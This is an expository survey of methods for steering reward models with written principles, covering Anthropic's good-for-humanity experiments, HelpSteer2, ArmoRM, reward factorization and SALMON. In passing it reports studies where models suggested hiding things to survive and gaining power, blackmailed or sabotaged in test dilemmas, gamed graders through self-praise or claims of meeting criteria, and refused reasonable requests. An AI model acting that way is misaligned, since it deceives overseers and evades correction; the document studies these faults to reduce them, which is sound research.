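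The researchers also asked the policies 65 questions about the five traits, chosen because the helpfulness-only chatbot had repeatedly answered them badly. The standard policy still suggested hiding whatever it needed to survive and building up its own power to deter rivals. The good-for-humanity policy with helpfulness data replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive. Both good-for-humanity policies scored much better than the standard one across the 65 questions. However, the trait model that produced these scores got its labels from the same kind of feedback model as the policies' own reward models, so it may miss the same problems.

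Multiple-choice questionnaires gave similar results, with significantly less inclination towards power, survival, wealth and coordination with other AIs. But the good-for-humanity policies answered "No" to nearly every question in a separate set of yes-or-no questionnaires about personality, politics, religion and ethics. When asked about welcoming immigrants, they declined to take a position. Some of the improvement on power and survival may come from this same reluctance to state preferences.

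### Why this is not prompt steering

The principles were in the feedback model's prompt, not in the reward models' input, so these experiments don't show that a new instruction can replace retraining. To get from the trait model to the "best for humanity" model, Anthropic had to relabel nearly 100,000 pairs and train another reward model. But nobody had to compare answers by hand for either set of principles, so the change required only computation and carefully written principles.

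Kundu and colleagues compared only the trained reward models, so they did not directly compare prompting with retraining. The feedback model was a prompted judge, with no training in how to apply principles. A direct comparison would have required running it on the nine trait tests, with a principle in its prompt, and comparing its accuracy with that of the reward models trained on its labels.

### Who decides what is good for humanity

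Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that the general approach leaves the AI to interpret what is good for humanity. They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and to come in some complicated way from the pretraining data. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges, who fall back on values such as justice and equity when rules and precedents don't settle a case. A model will have to fall back on such values more often when its principle is shorter.

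Later work suggests the worry is justified. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in 2023. They used five open models to judge whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which closely follows one of the good-for-humanity principles, the models' judgments were not unanimous in over 85 percent of conversations.

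That figure probably overstates the problem for Kundu's pipeline. The conversations were everyday ones, in which it is often unclear what the rule would require, and the models judged single answers instead of comparing two. Specific wording did not guarantee agreement, either. Two of the five rules that caused the most disagreement closely match Kundu's trait principles, one about caution and one about preferring human control.

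Better drafting can make interpretations of a rule more consistent. He et al. had one model judge conversations under twelve methods of interpretation borrowed from law, and measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when they reworded a rule about minimising threats to humanity to ask for actions that reduce global risks and harm. They point out that a rule every reader applies in the same way may still not be what its author intended.

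The choice of base model also affects which answers a reward model prefers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with identical preference data and settings, then used them to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based ones to words about individual achievement and freedom. The two converged only after training on roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point.

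Kundu's reward models had about that many comparisons, but this isn't reassuring, because a pretrained model produced the labels. Its interpretation of "good for humanity" would be in the data as well as in the reward model's starting point, and more labels would presumably reinforce it. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, the preference data could correct the base model because every base model was trained on the same labels. The 2026 experiments used small models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, but a related comparison of the underlying chatbots found that the difference between Gemma and Llama mostly grew with model size.

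### Teaching reasons instead of rules

Kundu and colleagues concluded that general and specific principles are both useful, and Anthropic still uses both. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, because it thinks reasons carry over better to new situations. It kept firm rules for a few high-stakes matters, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that relying on judgment makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. Claude uses the document to rank possible answers for training data, so the principles shape the labels here too.

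*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for teaching reasons, although its experiments concern policies, not reward models. In fictional dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 4 could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, it did so in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

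The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it was more likely to explain why. Training on the new transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 percent. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the drop.

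In another dataset, which looked nothing like the test, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts with reasoning, which had brought the rate down to about 1 percent. The advice also produced the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like cases without the added reasoning had not helped on held-out audits. The rate was 19 percent without a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice while referring to the relevant part of its constitution.

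These results fit Kundu's finding that general guidance can address faults it doesn't name, but they don't show that a reward model would score answers better if given reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained the policies mostly by having them imitate transcripts or read documents. They used a reward model only to choose which test-like transcripts to train on. Selecting transcripts by their score from Anthropic's general-purpose reward model worked worse than asking a language model to check that the assistant had resisted temptation. The researchers think the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations. The prompted judge had a much easier task, since it answered one narrow question while the reward model had to assess the whole transcript.

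## One model with a separate score for each attribute (HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM, 2024)

Anthropic's reward models for the five traits and for the good of humanity each gave an answer a single score, so changing the objective meant retraining. If a reward model gives several scores, such as one for correctness and one for brevity, a developer can instead change how much each score counts. In Llama 2 the scores came from two reward models, but in the designs below a single network produces all of them.

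With k attributes, the scores form a list s, the weights form a list w, and the reward is:

r = w · s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k

Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness and 1 for brevity, and answer B scores 3 and 4. With a weight of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on brevity, A wins by 3.4 to 3.2. With equal weights of 0.5, B wins by 3.5 to 2.5. If the weights sum to 1, B wins whenever the weight on correctness is below 0.75.

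### HelpSteer2: five ratings for every answer

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built for reward models of this kind. It has two answers to each of 10,681 requests, which come mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how advanced the language is) and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and quality control removed about half of the annotations.

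The reward model has the usual added layer, but with five outputs instead of one. Training brings each number s as close as possible to the annotators' rating a:

loss = (s₁ − a₁)² + (s₂ − a₂)² + … + (s₅ − a₅)²

The model is trained by regression, so each answer has its own target scores, and a 3 for correctness should mean the same thing whatever the request. The five scores also share a scale, unlike scores from separate Bradley-Terry models. Weighting the five scores equally still doesn't give them equal influence, because correctness ratings vary more than verbosity ratings (standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.76).

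The table shows the agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, and each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. It also lists the weights NVIDIA used with its 70-billion-parameter reward model, both to test it on the RewardBench benchmark and to train policies.

| Attribute | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight on RewardBench | Weight in policy training |
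|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.943 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.498 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.181 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.060 | −0.40 | 0 |

One example in the annotation guidelines quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks a yes-or-no question: does it contain any religious comments? The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. An answer that says the same in a full sentence gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. With the RewardBench weights, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence 6.7. If an operator who prefers full sentences changes the weight on verbosity from −0.4 to 0.4, the full sentence scores 8.3 and "No" stays at 7.6.

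NVIDIA's researchers chose their weights by searching for the values that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench. The weights therefore reflect the standard of quality used in that benchmark rather than an operator's wishes.

The 70-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3, scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, and a 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 percent, the highest score at the time. The five attributes alone don't explain these results, because the same Llama base scored only 66.1 percent after training on the original HelpSteer, which had the same attributes but weaker answers and only one annotator per answer.

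### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the request

A fixed set of weights suits some requests better than others. Safety should matter a lot when someone asks about poisons and very little when someone asks for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore had a small network choose the weights after reading the request. They built their model, ArmoRM, in four steps:

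1. They took an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and froze its parameters.
2. They fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each example had ratings for only some of the 19 objectives, so the loss skipped the rest.
3. They corrected each score for length, replacing sᵢ with s′ᵢ = sᵢ − λᵢ · s_verbosity. They chose λᵢ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.
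4. They trained the gating network g with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten sets of preference pairs, keeping everything else frozen. Its weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

The final reward for an answer to request x is R = g(x) · s′.

The third step was necessary because most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, and a gate that cannot assign negative weights cannot cancel this out. Suppose a short answer scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.3 for verbosity, and a long one scores 0.76 and 0.6. With λ = 0.3, the corrected helpfulness scores are 0.61 and 0.58, so the short answer now scores higher. The correction works only on average over the reference data, so a preference for length could remain on some kinds of request.

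The extra training needed only a CPU for the linear layer and a single GPU for the gate. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from. (These averages include an extra category, so they aren't comparable with NVIDIA's figures above.) Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit the design for the improvement, but ArmoRM also learned from additional data. Its accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4 to 97.3 percent, and the gate's training pairs included 80,000 from a mathematics dataset. A Bradley-Terry model trained further on the same pairs would have been a better baseline.

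They also wanted ArmoRM to be steerable, so that a developer who found it rewarding length could shift the weight to helpfulness. But they tested its accuracy only with the learned gate, so the experiment doesn't show how well it works when a developer sets the weights. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the separate scores more directly. It mixes pairs of ArmoRM's objectives into new targets, trains a small Llama policy on them, and measures the policy on five objectives, three of which were not used in training.

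ArmoRM's 19 objectives cover fewer than 19 distinct attributes. Two are helpfulness scores from different datasets, which the researchers kept separate because different judges had applied different guidelines. Others rate overall quality, and only one is about safety. All 19 also rely on internal features that the network learned when it was trained to predict a single overall preference.

*reward-lens* (2026), which describes a tool for looking inside reward models, compares ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model with one score. In Skywork, the gap between two answers' scores reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the network's layers, whatever the attribute. In ArmoRM this happened earlier on average, and at much more varied depths. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. But ArmoRM's layers were frozen before it had any separate objectives,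 so the cause must be the final readout or some other difference between the models.

### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

Comparing HelpSteer2's scores with those of rival reward models doesn't show whether rating attributes works better than asking people which answer they prefer, because the models were trained on different data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more fairly. The annotators who rated the HelpSteer2 answers had also chosen the better answer in each pair and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of label, starting each from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot.

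| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The scaled version multiplies the usual loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Pushing the combined model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved them raised its score to 94.1 percent.

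Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little if training uses everything the annotators recorded. Their results support this, since the best versions of the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other on RewardBench. However, such small gaps are hard to interpret because the team also used RewardBench to choose learning rates and checkpoints.

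More surprisingly, the five-attribute model scored lower on RewardBench than the model trained on helpfulness alone, even though the researchers chose its weights using RewardBench itself. They searched all weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million combinations, and kept the best. Annotators had rated helpfulness as overall quality, which is also what RewardBench measures, so the other four attributes could add little. Those attributes might have helped more on a test with several different objectives, but the researchers did not run one.

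Ratings and preferences contained different information. The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness ratings, but when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. This additional information probably explains why the combined method did best. When the researchers replaced the real preferences in its second stage with pairs derived from the ratings, accuracy was 92.9 percent, no better than after the first stage.

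The regression scores have practical advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, a developer can discard every training example rated below 3. That cutoff would make no sense with Bradley-Terry scores, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark's answers for the model that scored 94.1 percent.

### What reweighting cannot do

Changing the weights cannot reward an attribute that has no score, such as humour in HelpSteer2. NVIDIA later moved away from a fixed list of attributes by drawing principles from the written feedback in its HelpSteer3 data.

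A weighted sum of attribute scores can't represent some objectives, even when the model scores every relevant attribute. Each weight rewards either more of an attribute or less of it, never a moderate amount. In some cases, no choice of weights ranks a balanced answer first. Suppose one answer scores 4 and 0 on two attributes, another scores 0 and 4, and a third scores 1.9 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the better of the two lopsided answers always gets at least 2, while the balanced one gets 1.9.

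A target value for each attribute avoids this problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained some policies with SteerLM, which teaches a policy to write answers that match attribute values in its input. They asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 on complexity and verbosity, because asking for 4 on everything gave worse answers. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) also treats the HelpSteer2 attributes as targets. It scores answers by prompting a language model with an attribute's definition and a few scored examples, instead of training a reward model.

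Correlated ratings are also a problem. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so a straight-line prediction from one accounts for 89 percent of the variation in the other. The difference between an answer's two ratings has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points. Moving weight from correctness to helpfulness therefore changes few rankings, and those changes depend on small differences that may be partly noise.

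The attributes overlap partly because of their definitions. The guidelines count an answer as correct only if it also covers everything the request asked for, which is a large part of being helpful. Helpfulness also includes a judgment about length. In the pop song example, the annotators rated the full sentence as less helpful than the short answer, although it was just as correct and coherent. An operator who wants full sentences has to outweigh the preference for brevity already in the helpfulness score.

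Correlations between attributes also depend on which answers people rated. From HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, the correlation of helpfulness with verbosity fell from 0.256 to 0.060, and with coherence from 0.635 to 0.498. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that stronger models had made nearly every answer coherent, so helpfulness depended mainly on correctness. The answers also change as a policy trains, so weights that worked on the original data may stop working.

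Even when the reward model can score a new objective, the policy may not follow it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, studied policies that take the desired weights on helpfulness and verbosity as input. These policies became less reliable when the weights were unlike those used in training. To address this without retraining, the researchers had the policy generate several answers using weights close to the user's, then used the reward model to pick the best one by the user's own weights. On unusual preferences, this won up to 69 percent of comparisons with a method that generated the same number of answers using the user's exact weights.

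### Learning the attributes from users' choices

Someone has to name the attributes and choose the weights in all of these methods. Reward factorization learns both from comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's preferences are different mixtures of a few shared "base" scores. The reward for user i is then:

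rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

Here φ is the list of base scores that a neural network computes for each answer, and λᵢ is the list of weights for that user.

The method first requires comparisons from many users who have judged the same pairs of answers, arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition approximates this table as the product of user weights and base scores, which gives training a stable starting point. The method then adjusts the weights and scores together under the Bradley-Terry model.

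For a new user, the method keeps the base scores fixed and estimates only λ, using a small logistic regression. After each choice the user makes, it selects the next pair of answers to reduce the uncertainty about λ as much as possible. Fifteen comparisons selected this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

Most of the experiments used simulated users. In one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise and formal answers, and judged 100 pairs of answers as each user. In the other, it played 1,500 people using profiles from PRISM, a survey of chatbot users around the world, and produced about 110,000 labels. The base scores had no names, but when GPT-4 described the main patterns in the first dataset, it recovered some of the original traits, such as formal versus informal.

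On the first dataset, answers chosen using the fitted rewards beat the unpersonalised ones 77 percent of the time after 5 comparisons from a new user, and 85 percent after 20. A rival method, which turns the user's comparisons into an input for the reward model instead of fitting weights, reached 78 percent after 5 but only 80 percent after 20. A separate reward model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons to perform well, so 110,000 labels would be enough for about 220 users.

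Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 comparisons to fit the weights and 15 more as a test. They preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57.4 to 76.6 percent). Some volunteers chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent, perhaps because the base scores didn't include what they cared about. Those scores came from the simulated users with two traits each, so they covered only a few aspects of style. Reward factorization is therefore limited to a fixed list of attributes, as HelpSteer2 is, except that the original users determine the list.

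Reward factorization needs some labels, unlike prompting, but fewer than retraining. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with prompting on the PRISM users, who had each written instructions for how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Answers written under those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 percent of the time. Answers from reward factorization did so 76.7 percent of the time with 5 comparisons and 80.2 percent with 10.

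This comparison put prompting at a disadvantage. The simulated users judged answers by a whole profile, including age, values and habits, and the instruction was only one part of it. The instruction also went to the model that wrote the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reward model given the same instruction would have scored answers.

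## Changing the reward model's principles during training (SALMON, 2023)

An operator can in theory use a principle-following reward model to reward anything a sentence can describe, not just a fixed list of attributes. SALMON, by Sun and colleagues, was an early attempt at this. They trained one reward model, froze its weights, and rewrote its principles when the policy developed unwanted behaviors. They wrote that this gave them "full control over the preferences" of the reward model, but their experiments don't establish that much.

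### Labels that depend on the principles

A reward model has no reason to read its principles if the same answer wins whatever they are. SALMON's training data therefore had to include cases where a change of principle changes the winner. The researchers built the data in six steps:

1. A chatbot writes two answers to each of about 9,800 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The same chatbot later becomes the policy.
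2. The chatbot compares the two answers under each of ten principles, such as conciseness, ethics and creativity. The preference score for a principle is log P("A") − log P("B"), averaged over both orders of the answers.
3. The researchers write a negative version of each principle.
4. For each request, a program draws a random subset of the principles and replaces some of them with their negatives.
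5. The principle with the largest score difference sets the label. A negated principle counts in reverse.
6. The reward model trains on the request, the answers and the chosen principles, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

Averaging in step 2 offsets the chatbot's tendency to favour one position. Suppose the chatbot gives an answer a probability of 0.7 when that answer comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The log differences are 0.85 and −0.41, which average to a preference score of only 0.22.

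Sun and colleagues illustrate the labelling with three principles, one of them negated:

| Principle | Answer A | Answer B | Result as written | Result with Ethical negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 | A by 1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | B by 2 | A by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 | A by 1 |

The ethical principle has the largest difference, so it determines the label. Negating that principle changes the winner from B to A. The answers themselves don't change, so a reward model can predict both labels only by using the principles. Sun and colleagues also found that training on negated principles helped the reward model interpret prohibitions.

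A drawback of the labelling rule is that it ignores every principle except the most decisive one. If the scores in the example were added up instead, the two answers would tie at 11 under the original wording. According to the reward model's prompt, a good response should meet all the criteria, yet the label depends on only one. If an operator lists three principles, the result will probably be close to what the principle that separates the answers most would give on its own, even if the operator cares more about the other two.

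Some of the negative principles also aren't opposites of the positive ones. The negative of "Concise" describes a response that avoids addressing the task, rather than a long one. If an operator wanted longer answers, the reward model wouldn't have learned to prefer them from this pair of principles.

### The "Judging Principles" line

During reinforcement learning, the reward model's input has this order:

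request → answer → Judging Principles: [added prohibitions + standing principles] → score

SALMON's full prompt gives the reward model the role of a reviewer, lists the principles as annotation guidelines, and ends with "The quality of the output is". The model then outputs a number.

The researchers used 14 standing principles for this stage. They copied five word for word from the training list, including those on ethics and creativity, and added new ones on subjects such as numerical accuracy, vivid language and privacy. For each request, a program picked three of the 14 at random. If all were equally likely to be picked, each would apply to about one request in five, but the researchers made the consistent-reasoning principle more likely for reasoning problems and the ethical principle more likely for requests meant to provoke harm.

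Sun and colleagues sampled the principles at random to make the reward model's preferences more varied. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly leaves out random criteria at each training step, but specifically to counter reward hacking. A drawback of sampling principles at random is that an answer to a tax question might be scored for vividness. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the best principles depend on the request, and list random selection among the method's limitations.

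### Adding a prohibition instead of collecting labels

In early runs, the policy learned three ways to raise its score without giving better answers. It offered general advice when the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and over-explained, for instance by adding a similar worked example after solving a maths problem.

The usual remedy was to collect more preference data. A reward model is trained on answers from an earlier version of the policy. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers acquire features that were rare in that data, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. Developers therefore had labellers compare the new policy's answers, which let them reject the self-praise, and then retrained the reward model. Anthropic, for example, had found that it needed to update its reward models and policies weekly.

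Sun and colleagues instead wrote one prohibition for each habit and added it to the "Judging Principles" line, without changing the reward model's weights. For example, one prohibition was that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response. They call the prohibitions "markedly effective", but they don't report how often the policy showed each habit before and after they were added.

SALMON did measure how a prohibition affects the reward model. It took the comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness test and added a few sentences of self-praise, presumably to the worse answer in each pair, calling the response helpful, natural, accurate and safe.

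| Model | Helpfulness test | Harmlessness test | Helpfulness test with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before principle training | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| SALMON with helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON with harmlessness principles | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| SALMON with prohibitions | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |
| Chatbot asked which answer is more helpful | 68.4% | 44.2% | 20.0% |

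With helpfulness principles, self-praise cut the reward model's accuracy from 72.1 to 17.3 percent. With the prohibitions in its input, it scored 89.8 percent and lost only 2.3 points on the ordinary helpfulness test. This is good evidence that a short instruction can greatly change a fixed reward model's accuracy.

But the test is easy, because a model could score 100 percent by checking only which answer contained the added self-praise, without assessing the quality of either. The reward model did better with the self-praise than without it, so it must often have ranked answers by whether they contained the added text. Adding the praise to the better answer in half of the pairs would have shown whether the reward model could judge the rest of each answer regardless of the praise.

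The table also suggests that SALMON's own training caused much of the problem. The reward model scored 56.3 percent on the self-praise test before training and only 17.3 percent after. The chatbot that supplied the labels was about as easily fooled as the trained reward model, which probably learned the weakness from those labels. The prohibition was therefore partly a fix for a fault that the synthetic labels had introduced.

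Similar instructions have since worked on language models that grade answers without any reward training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found that one of their policies had learned to claim that its answers met the grading criteria. When they told the same judge to give no credit for such claims and regraded the suspect answers, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes criteria that guarded against reward hacking during training. Without them, the policy tended to produce overlong answers and odd artifacts that misled the judge, although this finding is based on reading examples rather than counting cases. According to DigitalOcean, the large commercial language model Kimi K2 also judged its own creative writing under rules of this kind, including "no initial praise, no justification".

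Somebody still has to notice each new habit and describe it. Sun and colleagues did this by reading the policy's answers, and suggested that a language model might do it instead. *AMARIS* (2026) describes such a system, in which a language model inspects answers from training for signs of hacking, quotes its evidence, and decides whether the scoring criteria need a "patch".

### Dromedary-2

The project's main product was Dromedary-2, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA-2-70b base model. The first stage of its training was supervised and used an improved version of Self-Align, a method from the earlier paper *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. In Self-Align, a language model writes answers with principles and a few examples in its prompt, then trains on those answers so that it can produce similar ones without the principles and examples.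 The second stage was reinforcement learning against SALMON's reward model.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 and LLaMA-2-Chat-70b, Meta's own chatbot, scored 6.88. Dromedary-2 had roughly matched Meta's chatbot after the supervised stage alone, with a score of 6.91, so nearly all of its lead came from reinforcement learning.

The principles can't take all the credit for that lead, because the reward also included two bonuses that a program calculated. One went to answers in the same language as the request, although a principle already asked for this. The other depended on length:

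length bonus = c × (tokens in the answer / 1024)

The coefficient c was 5 for general questions and −2 for reasoning questions. On a general question, a 600-token answer therefore received 1.95 more than a 200-token answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies that 88 percent of labellers would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

Sun and colleagues added the bonuses because the chatbot that labelled their data sometimes had trouble telling which answer was more helpful. They rewarded length because users and well-trained chatbots tend to prefer longer answers. GPT-4 may have the same preference, so the length bonus alone could have raised the MT-Bench score. A run with only the bonuses or only the principles would have helped to separate their effects.

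Dromedary-2's lead over Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat also depended on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. It rated Dromedary-2's answers better 88.3 percent of the time and LLaMA-2-Chat's 92.7 percent. The researchers left human evaluation for later.

Sun and colleagues put Dromedary-2's human input at six example conversations and 31 principles (17 for Self-Align and 14 for SALMON). Meta used 27,540 demonstrations and more than 1.4 million preference annotations for LLaMA-2-Chat. The difference is large, but the count for Dromedary-2 appears to leave out the principles used to train the reward model, their negatives and the three prohibitions.

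SALMON lists zero preference annotations for Dromedary-2, but the researchers first trained its reward model on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, plus 160,000 comparisons from a Stanford dataset. They avoided collecting new comparisons, which is a real saving for a team that can download old ones. But the result doesn't show that six examples and some principles are enough to train a chatbot from scratch.

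### One reward model for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness tests allow a rough comparison between changing the principles and training separate reward models, because Meta's two reward models were evaluated on the same tests. With helpfulness principles, SALMON's reward model scored 72.1 percent on the helpfulness test, almost the same as the 72.0 percent of Meta's helpfulness model. With harmlessness principles, it scored 71.2 percent on the harmlessness test, below the 74.7 percent of Meta's safety model.

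The near tie on one test and modest loss on the other are weaker evidence for prompting than they appear, because the reward model had already scored 71.8 percent on helpfulness and 70.3 percent on harmlessness before it was trained to use principles. Using the appropriate principles added only 0.3 points for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. Harmlessness principles had a much larger effect on the helpfulness test, where they cut accuracy by 12.6 points. The principles changed which responses the reward model favoured, but barely improved its judgment of the quality they named.

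Meta's models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prompting. Sun and colleagues would have had a much fairer baseline if they had trained one copy of their own reward model further on helpfulness labels and another on harmlessness labels.

They did train a separate policy under each set of principles. Each policy started from the LLaMA-2-70b base model and received 20 to 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The helpfulness set was the usual list of 14 principles, and the researchers wrote 11 new ones for harmlessness and eight for honesty. The policies then took a multiple-choice test on helpful, honest and harmless behaviour:

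| Category | Base model | Helpfulness principles | Harmlessness principles | Honesty principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 92% | 86% | 92% |
| Harmless | 91% | 88% | 93% | 91% |
| Honest | 77% | 77% | 79% | 80% |
| Other | 88% | 77% | 77% | 88% |

Each set of principles raised the score in its own category by two or three points. Those categories have only about 60 questions each, so each gain amounts to one or two questions. The largest changes were unintended 11-point drops in the "other" category. On harmlessness, the best SALMON policy still scored below ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat, which both scored 95 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that those chatbots had more specialised safety training, and note that SALMON's training requests weren't chosen to provoke harm.

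In one demonstration, Dromedary-2, before reinforcement learning, wrote 64 answers to a request for a hacking forum on the dark web, and the reward model picked the best one under each set of principles. It picked a short refusal under the harmlessness principles, and a refusal that also recommended places to learn about cybersecurity under the helpfulness principles. The researchers say they cherry-picked the questions, so the demonstration shows that changing the principles can change which answer the reward model picks, but not how reliably.

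Many of the harmlessness and honesty principles were new to the reward model, so they are relevant to whether it could follow any instruction. But the researchers tested only one new principle on its own, the prohibition on self-praise, and they didn't systematically check whether accuracy fell as principles became less like those used in training. Yu and colleagues later tested their reward model on principles they had left out of its training.

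In the last experiment, Sun and colleagues tried to make Meta's chatbot, LLaMA-2-Chat, refuse fewer reasonable requests. They removed the safety-related principles from the list of 14, leaving nine, and trained the chatbot with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of the deleted principles were about honesty, so the experiment changed more than the reward for caution. The chatbot's MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, with all of the gain in the first turn of each conversation. Sun and colleagues describe the method as "proven to be effective in reducing the false refusals", but MT-Bench measures the general quality of answers, and they did not report how often the chatbot refused before or after training.

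## Do reward models use the instructions they are given? (Context-aware reward models, 2024, and RMGAP, 2026)

Changing SALMON's principles changed which answers its reward model scored higher, but most benchmarks can't show whether a reward model uses its instructions. If one answer is better under almost any instruction, a model that ignores the instruction still scores well. Preference Bench, a test set with a written criterion for every comparison, has this weakness. Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter evaluation model, scored 95.1 percent on it with the criteria and 95.0 percent without them. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the better answer depends only on the instruction (*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, 2024).

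### Pairs that reverse

Each item has a request, two answers and two contexts. A context is text added to the reward model's input, so it works as an operator prompt. Answer A is right under one context, and answer B is right under the other.

In one example, the user requests a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamin C, dietary fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains. A is better if the criterion is the use of nutritional facts and historical data, but B is better if the criterion is attention to the economic impact on the food industry.

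A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario meant to imply it without stating it. In the scenario that favours A, a high school student is writing the essay for a nutrition class. In the one that favours B, a student is preparing for a business studies competition. The reward model has to infer what the student needs from the scenario.

A reward model that ignores the context ranks the two answers the same way both times, so it is right half the time. Without any context, every model scored between 49 and 53 percent.

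GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, starting from 42,000 requests with no single correct answer. For each request, it chose two criteria from different categories, such as formality and economic feasibility, and wrote an answer to suit each. After several rounds of filtering, 10,167 pairs remained for training and 1,000 for testing, with no request in both sets. The researchers judged 100 criteria items and 100 scenario items without seeing the labels, and agreed with the labels on 97 of the criteria items and 95 of the scenario items.

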